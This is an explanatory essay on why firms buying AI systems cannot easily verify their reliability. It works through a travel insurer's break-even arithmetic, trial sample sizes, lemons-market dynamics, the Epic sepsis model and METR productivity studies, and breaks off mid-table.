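# Buyers who cannot verify AI reliability and the risk of premature automation

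## What is it that buyers of AI cannot check, and when is automation premature?

Companies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, assessing insurance claims and drafting contracts. Buyers seldom know how often a system will do their particular work correctly. Vendors may know more, but some mistakes stay hidden from both. Economists have studied markets with hidden quality since the 1970s, usually using the examples of used cars, repair shops and doctors, and much of their work applies to AI. A firm may overrate a system and hand work to it too early or stop checking what it does, or it may trust no vendor and turn down a system that would have saved it money.

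### What the buyer sees

Suppose a travel insurer wants software to settle the 100,000 small claims it receives each year for problems such as lost bags and delayed flights. Its managers can easily find prices. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*, the sales page for an AI agent that handles customers' queries, lists a price of $0.99 per outcome, a set-up time of under an hour and a free 14-day trial. One kind of billable outcome is a "resolution", which Fin counts when the customer asks for no further help after the agent's last answer. But customers who believe a wrong answer or give up also ask for no further help, so the insurer could count its resolutions without knowing how many were correct. Fin also sells tools for monitoring quality, from $100 a month, but somebody at the insurer would still have to decide what the correct answer was.

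Vendors also publish accuracy figures. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) describes several new products for insurers, including one from the Paris company Shift Technology. Shift Technology says early adopters report 3% lower claims losses, 30% faster handling, a 60% automation rate and more than 99% accuracy in claims assessment. These figures may all be true, but the travel insurer cannot tell which insurers reported them, what sort of claims they handled, or whether the 99% covers only the claims that the system settled alone. Nor can it tell who decided that an assessment was right. The same article reports that a company called Finch compared insurers' estimates of property damage with estimates by public adjusters, who work for the policyholder, and found an average difference of nearly 50%. Finch sells to public adjusters and has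 an interest in a large gap. Still, where professionals disagree that much, an accuracy figure depends heavily on whose answer counts as right.

A demonstration gives the buyer some evidence, especially if the buyer picks the cases. In *Machine learning models and the market for lemons*, Wheeler describes a vendor that advertised the "most accurate" models for predicting the health of a population. (In economics, a lemon is a bad product that buyers cannot tell from a good one.) He calls the claim absurd, since accuracy on one population need not carry over to another, and he doubts that most hospital systems could evaluate it. He advises buyers to give the vendor one year's data, ask for a forecast of the next year, and grade the forecast themselves. Wheeler is a competitor, since he sells predictive models too, but his advice is sound for any firm that has a record of correct answers to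 grade against.

Benchmarks are public sets of test tasks with known answers. Two that simulate customer support give very different impressions of what AI can do. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, where an agent helps customers with faults in their telephone service, the best model scored 99.1% as of November 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where it handles requests from bank customers, the best score in early December was 51.3%. The scores differ largely because the banking agent has to look up more. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), a post by the company behind the banking test, explains that the agent must search 698 internal documents, and that a typical task draws on about 19 of them and takes nine or ten actions in the bank's software.

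Scores on the banking test have risen fast. When *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) introduced it in March, the best model completed about 25.5% of tasks on the first try, half of what the leading model completes now. A later model in Sierra's own trials completed 37.4% of tasks on the first try, but only 20.6% when it had to succeed in all four attempts. A claims desk, with its policy wordings and internal procedures, probably resembles the bank more than the telephone company, though this is a guess. An insurer that had seen only the telecom score would expect almost no errors.

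In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) draw a similar line between visible and hidden quality. Buyers can observe the price, the speed, the interface, how well the product fits their other software, and perhaps a few headline benchmark results. They often cannot observe how reliable the system is or what harm its errors cause later, and for many uses they cannot observe these even after buying it.

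### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before purchase, but an experience good only by using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as the respective examples, following Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even after use. Their typical example was repair work. The owner of a repaired car can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

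*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines a credence good more strictly, as one where an expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. The seller both diagnoses the problem and supplies the remedy, so it can cheat on either. An AI vendor that sells everyone the same product makes no such diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but keep the term because the buyer still cannot tell whether the advice was right. They cite a 2022 experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which people could still perceive an algorithm's advice as a credence good after using it repeatedly.

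A single AI product can belong to all three classes, depending on what the buyer does with it. Imagine that the insurer buys one general-purpose model and gives it to three departments:

- The software team asks for a piece of code and runs it against a set of tests before accepting it. If the code fails, the team knows within minutes. For this task the model is close to a search good, although Zhang and colleagues note that code may fail only in rare cases, which the tests may not include.
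- The finance team asks how many claims to expect next year. In a year it will know how good the forecast was, so the model is an experience good here, and a slow one. By then the team has already set its budget.
- The claims team asks whether a certain exclusion in the policy would hold up in court. If no customer ever challenges the exclusion, nobody finds out. The advice was a credence good, and it may have been wrong for years.

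So the class depends on both the task and the buyer's means of checking. A patient with medical training can judge a doctor's proposal, and the claims team could similarly pay a lawyer to review the advice, but the lawyer's fee would offset much of what the model saved.

In claims handling, some errors are easier to detect than others. When the system wrongly refuses a claim, some customers complain and the insurer learns of the error, but a customer whose claim is wrongly paid has no reason to write in. An insurer that estimates the system's error rate from complaints will therefore underestimate it and miss nearly all the wrongful payments.

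### What counts as premature

For a buyer, a system's reliability is how often it does the buyer's own tasks correctly, with more serious errors counting for more. A score on a public test is evidence about reliability, but sometimes weak evidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly. It sets average accuracy aside and measures whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults, predicts when it is likely to fail, and keeps its failures small. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the study found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. In simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so it cannot establish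 how these models behave elsewhere. The benchmarks also have faults, and the study left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

Premature automation means handing work to a system before the evidence justifies it, including evidence the firm could reasonably have obtained at the time. Over-deployment means using a system on more tasks, or with less checking, than its true reliability warrants. The two often occur together, but over-deployment can happen without anyone being at fault, if the available evidence supported the decision. A firm can also automate prematurely without over-deploying, if the system happens to be reliable enough for the work.

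Checking belongs in the definition because a system can be good enough only when someone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output but unacceptable on its own.

A buyer can misjudge a system's reliability even when the vendor is honest. A vendor that reports 99% accuracy may have measured it on other customers' easier claims, and the buyer mistakenly expects the same accuracy on its own claims.

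Job losses are also a separate matter from premature automation. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Among companies that had piloted AI or autonomous technology, 80% reported reducing their workforce, and they made cuts whether or not the technology was producing returns. Cuts without returns suggest that some firms automated before the evidence justified it. But a firm can also cut jobs because it has good evidence that a system works, or automate far too early and move its clerks to other work without dismissing anyone.

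Firms can also adopt too little AI. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants decide, over ten rounds, whether to hand a prediction to one of ten AI systems or make it themselves. When participants knew nothing about the individual systems, they relied on AI too much if bad systems were common and too little if bad systems were rare. Participants who could see everything relevant about each system avoided the bad ones, but they still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. These were individuals in an experiment, and companies may behave differently. Still, a remedy that only discouraged buyers from using AI would prevent some losses from bad systems but make buyers miss out on the benefits of good ones.

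### A break-even example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the number that the buyer cannot see. Say that a clerk at the travel insurer costs $6 a case and makes an undetected error in 1% of cases, and that each undetected error costs the firm $200. The full cost of a clerk is then 6 + 0.01 × 200 = $8 a case. The AI system costs $0.50 a case and makes undetected errors at some rate *e*, so its full cost is 0.50 + 200*e*. It beats the clerk only if

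0.50 + 200*e* < 8, that is, if *e* < 3.75%.

The vendor says the system's error rate is 2%. If that rate holds for the insurer's own claims, the system saves $3.50 a case. If the true rate is 6%, the insurer loses $4.50 a case, or $450,000 a year on 100,000 claims, even though its accounts show a large and immediate drop in handling costs.

| Who handles the claim | Handling cost | Undetected errors | Cost of errors | Total per case |
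|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $6.00 | 1% | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| AI, at the claimed rate | $0.50 | 2% | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| AI, at the true rate | $0.50 | 6% | $12.00 | $12.50 |
| AI at the true rate, with a clerk's review | $2.50 | 2% | $4.00 | $6.50 |

The last row assumes that a clerk reviews each decision for $2 and catches two-thirds of the errors. With that review, even the system with a 6% error rate beats the clerk working alone, so the insurer would not regret buying it. Running the system without review would hurt the insurer, and the vendor's claim makes that tempting. At an error rate of 2%, the review would save only 67 cents a case after its own cost, which a busy manager might give up, but at 6% it would save $6.

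The threshold also depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs $1,000 instead of $200, the AI's error rate has to stay below 1.55%, and if it costs $50, any rate below 12% is low enough. The more an error costs, the less the savings on handling matter and the more precisely the buyer needs to know the error rate.

The example also gives "premature" a definite meaning. Suppose the managers think there is a 70% chance that the true rate is 2% and a 30% chance that it is 6%. If they go live without a review and without finding out more, they can expect to save 0.7 × 3.50 − 0.3 × 4.50 = $1.10 a case, or $110,000 in the first year. A trial that revealed the true rate beforehand would let them keep the system if the rate was 2% and drop it if it was 6%, raising the expected saving to $2.45 a case, or $245,000. The trial is therefore worth up to $135,000. If it would cost $40,000, going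 live without it is premature, even if the rate later proves to be 2%. If it would cost $300,000, going live at once is reasonable, and if the rate proves to be 6%, the firm has over-deployed without having been careless. This assumes that a trial can tell 2% from 6%, which is harder than it sounds.

If buyers in general, not just the insurer, cannot tell a 2% system from a 6% one, they will not pay more for the better system, and its vendor may leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection.

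The first question is when organisations give AI systems more work, or check them less, than the true error rate warrants, since not knowing that rate can just as well make them hold back. The second is which institutions would correct the mistake at a tolerable cost. The possibilities considered here are a duty on vendors to publish their error rates, a certificate from a third party, and a contract under which the vendor pays the $200.

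## Why can a firm not find out by testing?

The travel insurer can test the vendor's system on old claims, count the mistakes, and buy only if there are few enough. A firm of its size can afford a trial that measures common, fairly cheap errors. Rare and expensive errors are harder to test for, and a trial helps little with questions nobody knows the right answer to.

### How many claims to check

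The system beats a clerk if it makes undetected errors on fewer than 3.75% of claims. Suppose the insurer draws *n* past claims at random and the system gets all of them right. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 3.75%, that chance falls below 5% at 79 claims. So a run of about 80 claims without an error shows, at 95% confidence, that the system beats a clerk.

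But a good system will usually fail this test. One with a true error rate of 2% has only a one-in-five chance of processing 80 claims without a mistake. To pass good systems while still rejecting bad ones, the insurer has to check more claims and tolerate some errors. For instance, it could check 600 claims and accept up to 14 errors. A system with an error rate of 3.75% would then pass only about 4% of the time, while one with an error rate of 2% would pass a little over three-quarters of the time.

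Some mistakes cost far more than $200. If one claim in 1,000 leads to a wrongful refusal, a lawsuit and a $10,000 bill, that adds $10 to the average cost of a claim, which is more than the $8 total cost of having a clerk handle it. To rule out a rate higher than one in 1,000, the insurer needs to see about 3,000 claims without such a mistake.

| What the insurer wants to know | Claims to check | Errors allowed | Cost at $40 a claim |
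|---|---|---|---|
| Is the error rate below 3.75%? (quickest test) | 80 | 0 | $3,200 |
| Is it 2% or 6%? | 160 | 4 | $6,400 |
| Is it 2% or 3.75%? | 600 | 14 | $24,000 |
| Are disasters rarer than 1 in 1,000? | 3,000 | 0 disasters | $120,000 |

The last column shows the cost of finding the right answers. The insurer's files already contain the clerks' old decisions, but clerks make undetected errors in 1% of cases. A system with a true error rate of 2% would seem to have a rate of about 3% if it were graded against those decisions. If it had learned the clerks' mistakes, it would look better than it is. The table assumes that the insurer instead pays two senior assessors $20 each to decide each test claim afresh.

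Even $24,000 is not much for a firm that could lose $450,000 a year on a bad system, so sample size alone does not explain why a large insurer would skip the trial. But the arithmetic holds only if next year's claims resemble the test claims and the system stays the same. An airline strike can change the mix of claims within a week. Fraudsters who discover what the system lets through will send more of it, and vendors often replace their models. The insurer can rerun its 600 graded claims on each new version at little cost, but the claims slowly go out of date.

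A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate on one kind of claim. A system might err on 2% of all claims but on 20% of those that involve two separately booked flights, which make up one claim in twenty. A sample of 600 would contain about 30 such claims, and the system would get about six of them wrong. The insurer would notice the pattern only if it thought to sort the claims this way.

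### Uneven reliability

AI researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence." A system can answer one question perfectly and give a confident but wrong answer to a similar one. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) examines the consequences for a buyer who knows how good a system is on average but not where it fails.

Picture all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answer at some scattered points on the line. For a task between two known points it interpolates, which means that it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off the value. The true answers wander up and down at random between the points (Gans uses Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a randomly jostled particle), so the guess gets less dependable further from a known point. If a gap has length *X* and the task lies at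 distance *d* from one end, the expected squared error is

*d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*.

This is zero at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals *X*/4. Its average over the whole gap is *X*/6. Wider gaps therefore do more harm, both because the average error in them is larger and because more tasks fall into them.

Gans illustrates the second effect with a bridge. The known points are pylons, and the planks between them sag more when the span is long. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If anything over 6 metres is unsafe, the bridge looks safe by the engineer's average, but the walker should refuse to cross. Statisticians call this the inspection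 paradox.

In the full model the known points fall at random, with an average of *λ* points per unit of distance. The average gap is then 1/*λ*, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/*λ*, again because long gaps contain more tasks. Dividing by six gives the average squared error that a user meets:

(2/*λ*)/6 = 1/(3*λ*).

Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Gans gives the user a payoff of 1 minus the squared error divided by *q*, and a payoff of 0 for doing without the AI. The parameter *q* is the extra value of a correct answer over the alternative, divided by the cost of a unit of squared error, so it is large when errors are cheap and small when they are expensive. A user who cannot see where the gaps are has to accept the average, and should adopt the system only if 1 − 1/(3*λq*) is at least zero, that is, if

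*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*).

Suppose a benchmark contains one question from each gap, whatever the gap's length. The average squared error on it will be only 1/(6*λ*), half the average that users face. With two known points per unit of distance and *q* = 0.1, a user relying on the benchmark would expect to gain 0.17 per task but would actually lose 0.67. Anyone with a *q* between 1/(6*λ*) and 1/(3*λ*) who trusts this benchmark will adopt the system too early.

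This result depends on how the benchmark's makers choose their questions. If they drew tasks in the same proportions as the user's own work, the two averages would agree, and a benchmark of mostly hard questions would err in the other direction. The insurer avoids this bias by randomly sampling its own claims. The model is also deliberately simple, and Gans does not fit it to data from any real system, so the factor of two is an illustration, not an estimate for AI products in general.

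Better models help the blind user in this account. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, well within the limit. But the spans are still uneven, and the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. Gans suggests this is why surprising failures persist even as benchmark scores rise.

A user who could see the expected error before each task, which Gans calls calibration, could hand over only the safe tasks and so gain something from any system, even one too unreliable for blind use. For a system exactly at the threshold, where blind use is worth nothing on average, Gans's formulas imply that a perfectly calibrated user would hand over about 61% of tasks and gain about 0.34 per task, where a perfect answer is worth 1. For the insurer, calibration could mean a system that settles claims when its confidence is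 high and passes the rest to a clerk. But to check whether that confidence is justified, the insurer would again need claims with known answers.

Without such a signal, users have to learn from experience where the system works. Gans imagines a user who always tests the kind of task they are least sure about and assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. He derives an upper bound on how much uncertainty can remain after a given number of tests. If reliability varies unevenly across tasks, halving the bound takes about four times as many tests when tasks differ in only one respect, and about 2,000 times as many when they differ in ten. (These figures use one of Gans's two families of assumptions and a particular degree of unevenness, and ignore logarithmic terms.) Firms can therefore learn fairly quickly how well a system handles a standard form, but much more slowly how well it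 handles whatever customers happen to ask.

Caution can also stop a firm from learning what a system can do. When mistakes are expensive, a firm will use the system only where it has good evidence that doing so is safe, so it will collect no evidence about other uses. If a new version fixes the old weaknesses, the firm may not notice and may keep paying people to do work the system could now do well.

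### Using a system without learning how good it is

A firm that skips the trial might still learn from daily use how reliable an AI is, depending on the feedback it gets. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested this in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* with 1,263 people recruited online. Participants guessed how many dots were in a picture, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their guess. They did this 16 times, with a new picture each time and a small payment for accuracy. The pictures had between about 900 and 3,100 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed.

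The algorithm always underestimated the number of dots, because it counted those in three small areas at the edges of the picture and scaled up, while the dots were densest in the middle. Participants who saw only its estimates, with no explanation of the method and no right answers, kept moving their guesses towards the algorithm's, on average, in all 16 rounds. A few wrote afterwards that the estimates seemed low, but one thought they were too high.

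The researchers showed some participants how the algorithm worked, with the three areas marked on the picture. These participants followed the algorithm less, but their guesses did not improve and may have got worse. Others learned the true number after each round, and their guesses ended up much closer to it. Participants who got both the explanation and the true number did about as well as those who got neither.

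In the 2022 paper, the researchers concluded that algorithms have traits of a credence good. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a revision that adds a second part to the experiment, moves that argument to an appendix and warns that such results depend heavily on the task. The experiment gives good reasons for this caution. In 14 of the 16 rounds, the flawed algorithm was closer to the truth than the average first guess of people without help, so following it was not foolish. And those who learned the true number could use it as a starting point for the next picture, which would improve their guesses even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm.

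In the second part, the flaw mattered in only half of the pictures, and 302 participants received both the explanation and the right answers. They followed the algorithm more closely on the pictures where it worked well. So people can learn where a system is reliable, at least when someone tells them the right answers. Participants in the simulated AI market of Erlei and colleagues had less information, and they learned only a little during ten rounds.

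Hospitals usually learn eventually whether a patient had a given disease, but they can judge a model only if someone compares these outcomes with its predictions. The Epic sepsis model is a well-known historical case. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, developed the model to warn of sepsis, using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

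Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, but the model caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, about 7% of all patients with sepsis.

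A doctor on the ward would have noticed the false alarms but could hardly have recognized the missed cases as failures of the model, since the staff diagnosed many of those patients themselves. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. If so, a hospital could learn little from the published accuracy about how the model would perform without that tuning. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Michigan needed researchers, tens of thousands of records and an agreed definition of sepsis to find the problem, and many smaller hospitals have none of these available.

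### Misjudging the time saved

Users may be able to judge every output and still not know whether the system helps them. Programmers, for example, can check code by running it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

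Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers probably misjudged the effect because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A firm that automates a whole department has the same problem unless it leaves part of the work unautomated.

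The developers in the study that found that slowdown mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before the summer of 2025, and the researchers warned that the result might not hold for other settings or later models. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. METR estimated in that post that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first experiment, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The estimated reduction for new recruits was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

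METR does not trust these figures and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even when paid, and between 30% and 50% of those asked said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for this reason. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder. Some developers used several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. It is hard to measure how much a tool helps people once they depend on it, which is a reason for firms to run their trials early.

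Other measurements show much larger gains but have other weaknesses. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of threefold, though the same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could check public results of the work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. In a separate analysis of 5,305 sessions by seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings were between 1.5 and 13 times, and the author considers even these a soft upper limit on the real gain.

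So AI now probably makes many programmers faster, but neither they nor METR can say with much confidence by how much. The insurer should therefore be wary of treating its staff's opinion on whether the system saves them time as a measurement.

### When testing is enough

However, much of the work that firms give to AI is as easy to check as the software team's code. A clerk, for example, can compare an extracted invoice total with the invoice in seconds. In such cases the firm does not need to know the system's error rate beforehand, because it can catch most errors as they occur.

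Checking can still become the slow step when the system produces a lot. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI programming tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more independent agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the delay came from code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. These firms were able to check the work, but doing so used up part of the productivity gain.

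Large firms can also run experiments. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of AI coding tools inside a large company, and Becker and colleagues cite its result as a 21% speed-up, though on an artificial task. METR has since found a way around its problem with developers who refuse to work without AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had AI, but they were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make the same program run faster, so the results could be graded by timing the program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. A firm could compare two vendors this way, but it would learn only which system is better for the task, not whether either is better than its present staff.

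Newer models also fail less often, so ordinary testing takes fewer claims. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% is so far below the insurer's limit of 3.75% that a test of 130 claims, allowing at most one error, would be enough, and the system would pass about 86% of the time. A system with a 2% error rate needs a test of 600 claims. But the number of claims needed to rule out a disaster does not fall, because it depends on how often the insurer can tolerate one. A long run without trouble even makes it tempting to stop checking before the 3,000th claim.

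For a large insurer with routine claims, then, testing largely solves the problem. For a small competitor with 2,000 claims a year, the same trial can cost more than its result is worth. Finding out whether the error rate is 2% or 6% takes about 160 graded claims and costs $6,400, however many claims the firm handles. In the break-even example, knowing the answer was worth at most $1.35 a claim in the first year, or $2,700 for the small firm. The firm can reasonably go live without a trial, since the expected saving is still positive. If the true rate is 6%, it will have over-deployed without having automated prematurely, and so will every other small insurer that made the same calculation.

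A bigger budget also doesn't help much with the claims team's question about the policy exclusion. The insurer can ask three lawyers instead of one, but only a court could settle it.

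## What happens in a market where buyers cannot see quality?

A small insurer that cannot afford to trial an AI system has to judge it by what it knows about AI systems in general. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how buyers in this position can drive good products out of a market.

### Why good vendors leave

People who have owned a car for a while know whether it is a lemon, but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Buyers will pay no more than the average car is worth, which is too little for owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars drop out as well.

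The same could happen to vendors of claims software. A clerk costs the travel insurer $8 a claim, including the cost of the clerk's errors, and each undetected error costs $200, so a system with error rate *e* is worth at most 8 − 200*e* dollars a claim. Suppose five vendors sell such systems, and each can handle the same number of claims. The more reliable systems cost more to run because they use larger models and people check the doubtful claims.

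| Vendor | Error rate | Worth to an insurer, per claim | Cost to the vendor, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $7.00 | $4.80 |
| B | 1% | $6.00 | $3.70 |
| C | 2% | $4.00 | $2.50 |
| D | 3% | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| E | 3.5% | $1.00 | $0.40 |

Each system is worth more than it costs to run, so all five vendors could find customers if insurers could see the error rates. But insurers know only that these five systems exist, not which vendor sells which, so they will pay no more than the average value of $4.00 a claim. Vendor A cannot cover its costs at that price and leaves. The other four systems are worth $3.25 on average, which is too little for B. After B leaves, the average falls to $2.33, and C leaves too. D and E, the two worst systems, are worth $1.50 on average, which covers both vendors' costs, so neither leaves. If each of the five vendors had handled one claim, insurers and vendors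 together would have gained $7.40. With only D and E handling one claim each, they gain $1.40.

Unlike a bad car, which is at worst worthless, a bad AI system can leave its buyer worse off than before. If E's error rate were 6%, using its system would cost an insurer $4 a claim more than using clerks, even if E gave it away. The average value of the five systems would start at $3.00, so A and B would leave. That would lower the average to $0.67, so C and D would leave too. Nobody wants E's system, so the market would close, even though four of the five systems were worth buying.

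Akerlof's numerical example also ends with no trade. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that at 0.75*p*, which is always less than the price, so no cars are sold even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

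Sellers of good products stay in the market if the price buyers offer for average quality is high enough for them. In an exercise from CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Asymmetric information*, six of ten cars are worth $9,000 and four are worth nothing. Buyers offer the average value of $5,400, and the owners of good cars accept anything above $4,500, so all ten cars sell. Similarly, if vendor A could run its system for less than $4.00 a claim, it would stay, and so would the others. Software often costs very little to run for one more claim, so a vendor that has already built a reliable system may keep selling it at the average price. But that price may not cover the cost of building the system.

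### What the argument assumes

In Akerlof's car market, sellers know more about quality than buyers but cannot prove or guarantee it, and better cars cost more to supply. Buyers cannot judge a single car, but they know the average quality of the cars on sale and lower their offers when it falls.

AI vendors do not always know more than their customers. A vendor that has never seen an insurer's claims may know no better than the insurer how its system will handle them. Akerlof notes that if buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality, the market works as usual, and the price depends on expected quality. Buyers will still sometimes be disappointed, but good vendors have no special reason to leave the market, because they do not know that their products are better.

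Whether the market automates too much or too little depends on what we assume about buyers. The insurers in the example are wary and rational, and they pay $1.50 for systems worth $1.50 on average. Those who happen to pick E lose 50 cents a claim and those who pick D gain 50 cents, but as a group they do not overpay. They automate too little, and with poor systems, so their behavior does not explain over-deployment.

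Over-deployment occurs only if buyers overrate the systems on sale. Suppose the insurers do not notice that A has left and keep paying $4.00. The four remaining systems are worth $3.25 on average, so each claim costs the insurers 75 cents more than it would with clerks. Their mistake also keeps B and C in business, so the market is larger and its average quality higher than if the insurers had been careful.

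Some evidence suggests that real buyers are less wary than those in Akerlof's model. Wheeler expects sellers of poor predictive models to undercut sellers of good ones, yet he also mentions a price of $900,000 for an "early intervention" system for police that nobody had evaluated. He adds that his own firm can easily beat such prices and that the lemons have not driven him out. This is one competitor's anecdote, but wary buyers would hardly pay that much. The over-reliance that Erlei and colleagues observed when bad systems were common also suggests a lack of wariness.

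### Why vendors may not build a reliable system

The cars in Akerlof's market are already good or bad, but AI vendors choose how reliable to make their systems and bear much of the cost before the first sale. Zhang and colleagues model two vendors that each choose between a basic and a reliable technology. The reliable one saves each user errors worth *v*, but it is slower, and the user loses *ℓ* from the delay. The vendor pays an extra *c* per user to run it and a fixed amount *F* to build it.

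A reliable vendor can buy an amount *x* of certification, at a cost of *kx*²/2. The certificate is always truthful, but only a share of buyers understand it:

*λ* = *λ*₀ + *ρx*.

Here *λ*₀ is the share who recognise reliability without any certificate, and *ρ* measures how well certification works. Everyone else notices that the reliable system is slower and gives it no credit for making fewer errors. The average buyer therefore sees an advantage of

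Δ = *λv* − *ℓ*,

although the true advantage is *v* − *ℓ*. Buyers also differ in which vendor suits them, for example because of the software they already use, and *t* measures how much they care about this.

The vendors choose their technology, then any certification, then their prices. If both choose the same technology, they split the market and earn *t*/2 each, minus *F* if they are reliable. A certificate would win neither of them any customers, so neither buys one. If only one is reliable, it earns

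(3*t* + Δ − *c*)²/(18*t*) − *kx*²/2 − *F*,

and its basic rival earns (3*t* − Δ + *c*)²/(18*t*).

Two limits on *F* follow. The lead limit is the highest fixed cost at which a vendor would build the reliable system while its rival stays basic. With *B* = 3*t* − *c* − *ℓ* + *λ*₀*v* and *D* = 9*tk* − (*ρv*)², the vendor's best amount of certification is *ρvB*/*D*, and

lead limit = *kB*²/(2*D*) − *t*/2.

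The match limit is the highest fixed cost at which a vendor with a reliable rival would rather be reliable too:

match limit = *t*/2 − (3*t* − Δ + *c*)²/(18*t*).

In an equilibrium, neither vendor gains by changing course alone. Both vendors staying basic is an equilibrium if *F* is at or above the lead limit, and both being reliable is an equilibrium if *F* is at or below the match limit. One basic and one reliable vendor can coexist only if the lead limit is higher than the match limit and *F* lies between them.

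With the illustrative values *t* = 1, *k* = 1, *v* = 2, *ℓ* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3, *λ*₀ = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, *B* is 2.9 and *D* is 8. A lone reliable vendor would buy 0.36 units of certification, which would raise the share of buyers who understand from 20% to 38%. The average buyer would see an advantage of 0.56, less than a third of the true 1.8. The lead limit is 0.026 and the match limit is 0.084.

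To find out what society would gain, Zhang and colleagues count the benefit to every user of the reliable system, including those who did not understand the certificate. If the reliable vendor serves a share *s* of the market, the gain compared with two basic vendors is

*s*(*v* − *ℓ* − *c*) − *kx*²/2 − *t*(*s* − ½)² − *F*.

The term with (*s* − ½)² is the loss from buyers choosing a vendor that suits them less well. With the best choice of *x*, the gain is positive for any *F* below 0.756.

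| Fixed cost of the reliable system | What the vendors build | Would society gain from one reliable vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.026 | Both reliable | Yes |
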